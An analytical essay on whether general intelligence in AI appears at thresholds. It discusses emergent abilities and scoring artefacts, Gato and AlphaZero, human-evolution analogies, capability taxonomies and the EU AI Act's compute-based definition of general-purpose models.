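GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion weights, and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion. GPT-2 could do some tasks without further training, but badly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, while GPT-3 scored 81.5 from an instruction alone and 85 with examples in the prompt. GPT-3 could also use a made-up word in a sentence after reading a single definition. Compared with GPT-2, it seemed to have acquired a new way of learning.

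Much of the impression that generality appears suddenly comes from comparing two models that differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million weights. On most tasks they found "relatively smooth scaling" across the range. The benefit of examples in the prompt often grew with size, so larger models were better at learning as well as at performing. This looks like a gradual increase in generality of learning. However, no model had between 13 billion and 175 billion weights, so a jump in that interval would not have shown up.

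### Do abilities emerge suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described tasks on which performance did not improve smoothly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. On a test of arithmetic with two-digit and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and then their scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA made the same jump at 68 billion. Another test required models to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at full size, but Google's PaLM succeeded at 540 billion weights.

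Wei and colleagues noted that better training data might lower these sizes. They also raised the most important objection, that tests giving credit only for perfect answers can hide steady improvement.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that emergent abilities might be a "mirage" of this kind. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the jumps they examined disappeared when they replaced all-or-nothing scores with smooth ones, such as the probability the model assigns to each correct token.

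Suppose a task has ten parts and an answer counts only if every part is right. If a model gets each part right with probability *p*, and the parts are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Accuracy on each part | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

In the right-hand column, a model that improves from 50% to 70% on each part seems to make no progress, while one that improves from 80% to 99% seems to gain a new ability. Someone who saw only that column could easily conclude that the models lacked a component until they reached about 80% on each part.

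This explanation has limits. Wei and colleagues pointed out that abrupt gains also appear on multiple-choice questions, which have no parts to multiply together. All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes appropriate. A computer program with one wrong line in ten may be useless, and one wrong digit in an account number can send money to the wrong person. In such cases the jump in usefulness is real, even though the underlying skill improved steadily.

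Induction heads show that not every jump is a product of scoring. Aoyama and colleagues tracked four measures as the heads formed, and only accuracy could not show progress until the model's top choice was correct. Another measure, the average rank of the right word among the model's guesses, would have revealed slow progress, but all four changed abruptly at about the same time.

The debate has since moved away from whether the curves jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews a proposal by Du and colleagues to define emergence by a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, instead of by its size. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if models have it only when their loss is below some threshold. This explains why a small model with good training data may have an ability that a larger one lacks, but not why the jump occurs where it does.

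The same review covers work by Lu and colleagues, who argue that supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language combined. If so, most of the jumps need no separate explanation, and the main question is how in-context learning develops. Some of the disagreement is also about what "emergent" means. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), several studies call an ability emergent just because nobody explicitly trained the model for it, but such an ability could still improve slowly and steadily.

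Researchers now largely accept that the probability a model gives to the right answer often improves smoothly while its test score stays flat. Wei and colleagues had also found this on six of their own tasks. But nobody has a general way to predict from the smooth measure when a useful ability will appear.

### Why a smooth average can hide sudden changes

Leading models as a group seem to have improved gradually. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one capabilities index. The best score on this index rose from 125.8 in March 2023 to 167 in September 2026, or about 12 points a year, through many small steps. The index rose faster after April 2024, but this was a change of pace rather than a threshold.

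Individual abilities could still have arrived suddenly. If a hundred abilities each switched from absent to complete overnight, on different dates spread evenly over 50 months, their average would rise by two percentage points a month and look like steady progress. It would look the same if every ability improved slowly, so we can't tell from the average which happened.

An average would reveal a jump if a large share of abilities depended on a single general ability, because they would all improve when it arrived. The index shows no such jump, which is some evidence that leading models did not cross a threshold of that kind between 2023 and 2026. This evidence does not cover GPT-3 and earlier models, so such a threshold might lie there.

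### Which kind of threshold?

Several of these results show thresholds in effect, although what changed gradually differs from case to case. None clearly shows a threshold in mechanism, in which an ability appears because a new component arrives all at once.

| Finding | What changed gradually | What changed abruptly | Kind of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tasks | Number of training tasks | The model's strategy, but only with unlimited data per task | In effect, if the predicted limit is right |
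| Induction heads | Attention scores | The model's attention and its error | In effect |
| Arithmetic with all-or-nothing scoring | Probability of getting each part right | The share of perfect answers | In effect if only perfect answers are useful, otherwise a drawn line |
| Epoch AI's index | Performance across many benchmarks | Nothing visible | None |

The classification of induction heads is debatable, because a trained network either has a working one or doesn't. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 copies of a network on 94 chains. All the copies had the same design and the same tasks, yet some ended up with a component that the others lacked. This is a difference of kind between the finished networks, but the component didn't arrive in one step, because the weights behind it had been growing long before the error fell.

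## Where does the human case put the line between narrow optimizers and pretrained models?

The thresholds that appear during training concern particular abilities, such as copying a pattern or adding three-digit numbers. We can't tell from them which ability makes a system general, and many people look to human evolution for an answer. Each explanation of the gap between humans and other apes suggests a different way to look for the line between narrow and general systems. If humans gained a new mental component, we should look for a component that general AI systems have and narrow ones lack. If humans gained more of something that apes also have, we should measure that quantity in AI systems and find where their abilities change. If the gap opened smoothly, we should describe each system by several measurements and expect no line.

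### Six systems

AlphaZero needs a complete training run from random weights for every new game because, as Plaat points out, a network that has learned shogi can't play Go well. In chess, 5,000 specialised processors generated practice games, and Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. That took about 20 million games, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, less than a hundredth as many.

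Although AlphaZero never saw a human game, during training it found and often played all 12 of the most common human openings in a large online database.

Gato, which DeepMind built in 2022, could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks, all with the same weights. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind turned words, image patches, button presses and robot-arm movements into one long sequence of tokens, then trained a transformer with 1.2 billion weights to predict the next word or action.

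Reed and colleagues count 604 tasks for Gato, which scored over half as well as an expert program on more than 450 of them. The count seems to consist of 596 control tasks and eight collections of text and images. Each of 254 levels in a single simulated 3D world counts as a task, and so does a huge body of English books, web pages and code. A different way of counting would make Gato look much narrower or much broader.

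Gato was less impressive at learning. It had only stacked red blocks on blue ones, so to teach it to stack blue on green, the researchers recorded 500 demonstrations over 2 hours and 45 minutes and trained it further on them. It then succeeded 60% of the time, whereas a network trained only on those demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato's broad training helped a great deal here but not on a boxing game, which a network starting from random weights learned better.

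Later robot systems also needed demonstrations. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a successor that needed 100 to 1,000 demonstrations for each new task on a real robot. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) takes a different approach, adapting a model already trained on text and images. Frontier models can now learn some unfamiliar grid games with no further training, although these games are much simpler than handling real objects.

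The table compares Gato and AlphaZero with four other sorts of system. The entries for the other four describe typical examples.

| System | Tasks it does | What a new task costs | Source of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm | Predicts what each user will click, watch or buy | New records of behaviour and more training, though a new user may cost only a few clicks | Users' past choices |
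| AlphaZero, one trained copy | One board game | A full training run, about 20 million games to pass Stockfish at chess | The rules, and games against itself |
| Gato | 604, by its makers' count | Further training, often on hundreds of demonstrations | Recordings of specialist programs, with some text and images |
| Protein or weather model | Predicts protein shapes, or the weather | New data and a new training run | Known protein structures, or past weather |
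| Small language model | Many text tasks, often badly | A prompt for easy tasks, further training for others | Text that people wrote |
| Frontier model, such as GPT-6 Astra | Most kinds of work with text and code, at uneven quality | Often only a prompt, and about $340 for an unfamiliar ARC game | Text and other material that people made, plus practice on problems with checkable answers |

Pretrained models in this table are not always general. Some protein models learn by predicting hidden parts of millions of protein sequences, much as language models predict text, and they know only about proteins. The range of the training data therefore matters more for generality than whether a model is pretrained. AlphaZero's learning method works on several games, but each system it produces plays only one.

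A system can also learn quickly and still be narrow. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained could learn a new linear rule from 16 examples, but they couldn't do anything else.

### If humans gained a new component

If the decisive change in human ancestors was a new mechanism, then to draw a line between narrow and general AI, researchers would have to identify the equivalent mechanism in AI, show that general systems have it and narrow ones don't, and check that removing it makes general systems lose their generality. The current candidates don't separate general systems from narrow ones well.

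Stockfish, for example, can only play chess, but it uses recursion, applying an operation to its own output, to a depth that no human could manage. To judge a move, it works out the position that would follow, then the positions that could follow that one, and so on for many moves. It then passes the values of the final positions back up the tree to score the original move.

In-context learning doesn't separate the two classes either. Induction heads form in language models with only 50 million weights and in tiny networks trained on random sequences. A recommendation algorithm that reads a user's last few clicks as a sequence also adapts to new users without changing its weights. Researchers have found something like variables inside a language model, which may be closer to what Penn and colleagues think makes humans special. That finding would help place a line only if researchers looked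 for the same thing in narrow systems and didn't find it.

Supporters of a special component could reply that in humans it operates on any concept, whereas Stockfish's recursion operates only on chess positions. This is a good reply, but it changes the criterion from whether a system has the component to the range of material the component works on, which could be one game, a shop's catalogue or anything people can put into words. That range can grow in small steps even if the component itself is either present or absent.

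Yudkowsky's "core" of generality and Deutsch's creativity are harder to test, because neither man has described his candidate precisely enough for anyone to look for it inside a network.

### If humans gained more of the same

If human abilities jumped because some quantity grew, where the line falls depends on which quantity it was. Size is the obvious candidate, since human brains have more neurons than other apes' brains. Reed and colleagues trained versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, and the larger versions did better on the training tasks and generally needed fewer demonstrations to learn a new one. But three sizes are too few to show whether performance jumps. The experiments on artificial tasks found thresholds in the number of training tasks, but the thresholds moved when researchers changed the network or the task.

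We get a more interesting answer for Gato from information capacity, the quantity that Cantlon and Piantadosi propose. Reed and colleagues wrote that Gato would ideally learn a new task from a demonstration in its prompt. Its context was too short to hold enough of a demonstration, so they trained it further instead. We can estimate the shortfall from their figures. Their 15,700 recordings of a real robot stacking blocks contain 980 million tokens, or about 62,000 each, while Gato's context held 1,024 tokens. Each recording lasts 20 seconds, so Gato could take in about a third of a second at a time.

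Nobody could learn to stack blocks from a third of a second of film. Gato might have learned from the prompt if it had had room for 62,000 tokens, or it might have lacked the ability for other reasons. The case resembles the animal experiments in which a memory limit looks like a missing ability. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC games also depended heavily on how much of its history it could keep.

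This would in effect be a threshold, but it wouldn't separate narrow optimizers from pretrained models. Gato was pretrained on very varied data and still fell below the threshold for this task. The threshold also depends on the task, because a text puzzle with a 200-token example would have fitted into Gato's context. As a system's context grew, it would therefore become able to learn one sort of task after another, rather than becoming general at a single point.

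### If knowledge from other people made the difference

The cultural account emphasises a learner's ability to learn from others. A natural test is to give each system a written explanation of something unfamiliar and see whether its performance improves. AlphaZero fails because it cannot take in an explanation at all. A typical recommendation algorithm also fails, although it learns from people's behaviour. A small language model can use some explanations, and a frontier model can use many.

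This criterion comes closest to matching the usual contrast between chess engines and language models. But it excludes AlphaZero partly because AlphaZero doesn't need human help. A system that worked out physics alone from observation would also fail the test, and it would be odd to call that system narrow. Being able to use culture may be the easiest way to become general but not the only one.

### If there was no threshold

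If general intelligence is a continuum, it makes sense to give each system a profile. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rates systems from low to high on four dimensions. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside control, efficacy is how much it can affect its surroundings, goal complexity is how complicated its goals can be, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

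| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension except generality, so a system can be more powerful and more independent than a language model while having a narrower range. People who distinguish narrow from general AI often have several of these properties in mind at once. A regulator worried about accidents may care more about the car's autonomy and efficacy than about its range.

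The generality levels are less clear-cut than the table suggests. A level 1 system has mastered one task and can't transfer its abilities even to closely related domains. A level 2 system has mastered a family of related tasks, level 3 covers several different families, level 4 most human cognitive tasks and level 5 all of them. Only the definition of level 1 refers to transfer as well as performance. Gato could be at level 3 for handling text, images and robot arms, or lower if operating "successfully" means doing these things well. The two language models are at the same level although their abilities differ greatly.

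*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a more detailed profile, based on a list of human cognitive abilities. It argues that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and seldom compare systems with people reliably. More dimensions would separate the two language models better, but we can't use a profile to decide whether a system is general without first choosing how much each dimension counts.

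### Morris and colleagues' two columns

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) draws a line by classifying each system as narrow or general before grading its performance. It rates AlphaZero, AlphaFold and Stockfish as "Superhuman" narrow systems. It rates ChatGPT and Llama 2, as they were in September 2023, as "Emerging" general systems, the lowest level for an AI system. Chen and his co-authors would rate today's leading models much higher.

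A system belongs in the general column only if it can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues require learning because developers can't prepare a system for every possible use in advance, a reason that doesn't depend on comparing humans with apes. They deliberately ignore how a system works, so AlphaZero would stay in the narrow column even if researchers found a human-like component in it.

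The line between the narrow and general columns is still vague. Morris and colleagues hesitate to say how many tasks a system must pass, and they call the right proportion an open research question. Their scheme also requires a general system to be able to learn new skills, and it is unclear whether Gato meets this requirement, since it needs further training for a new task.

### The European Union's line

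The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, needs a line because it imposes duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models". The Act defines such a model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. It doesn't say how to check this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simple test with two parts:

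- **Computing power:** training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
- **Output:** the model can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission chose 10²³ because training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data typically takes about that much computing power. It calls computing power an "imperfect proxy" for generality, and the guidelines aren't legally binding.

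A draft had set the figure ten times lower, at 10²², according to a comparison of the two versions in the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that some small models among its reference examples were unrepresentative, because universities and other non-commercial groups had built them for research. That reason concerns who should carry legal duties, not where abilities change. Even the new reference examples fall on both sides of the figure, ranging from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

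We can see where the figure falls by applying it to GPT-3. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per weight per token:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is over the threshold of 10²³. The version with 13 billion weights took about 2 × 10²², which is under it. A model trained on the same number of tokens would reach the threshold at about 56 billion weights. Brown and colleagues found fairly smooth gains as the models grew, so there is no sign that the smaller model was a different kind of thing. By the same calculation, Gato took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a twenty-fifth of the threshold.

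The Commission's own examples show how little computing power settles. It lists eight models that would each use 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, without counting as general-purpose:

| What the model does | Does it pass the two-part test? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Yes |
| Generates speech from text | Yes |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes |
| Fills in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes |
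| Generates music from prompts and lyrics | Yes |
| Generates sound effects, with poor speech | Yes |
| Plays chess or video games | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | No |

The Commission still excludes the six that pass, because each can do only a narrow set of tasks. It also counts a model below 10²³ FLOP if the model is unusually capable across many tasks. The Commission therefore gives range priority over computing power, and it judges range by what a model can already do, so an excellent learning method would not help a chess system qualify.

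The Act has a higher threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a model could pose risks to the whole EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust this figure when technology changes. Both figures are conventions, which is reasonable because companies need a rule they can check before they have tested everything a model can do.

### Which lines depend on the human case?

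Some of these proposals use humans as evidence of how generality arises, while others use them only as a standard of comparison. A mistaken account of human evolution would weaken only the first kind, because comparing a system with humans doesn't require knowing how humans evolved.

| Proposed line | What it takes from the human case | If that account of human origins is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A special component | The reason to expect one | The reason disappears, though researchers might still find one in AI |
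| A critical quantity | A suggestion about what to measure | Thresholds measured in AI systems remain |
| Learning from explanations | The claim that this made humans general | The test is still useful, but need not mark the boundary |
| Morris and colleagues' columns | Skilled adults as a standard | Nothing changes |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels | Human tasks as the standard for levels 4 and 5 | Nothing changes |
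| The EU's definition | Nothing | Nothing changes |

One of the Commission's arguments does sound like a theory of human evolution. The Commission includes models that generate language because they can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it claims that no other sort of output gives such a wide range of abilities. But this claim is about AI models, and people can check it by comparing language models with image or audio models. Discovering that language had little to do with the success of early humans would not refute it.

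We can place the clear cases without the human analogy. A trained copy of AlphaZero is narrow because it plays one game and needs millions of games to learn another. A frontier model is broader because it does many things and can often learn new ones from a prompt. The analogy would matter most for systems in between, such as a small language model, which does many things badly, and Gato, which does many things fairly well but needs further training for new ones. If we had found in humans a component or quantity that makes a mind general, we could check whether Gato has it. We haven't, so whether to call Gato general depends on whether we care more about performance or learning, and on how efficient that learning has to be.
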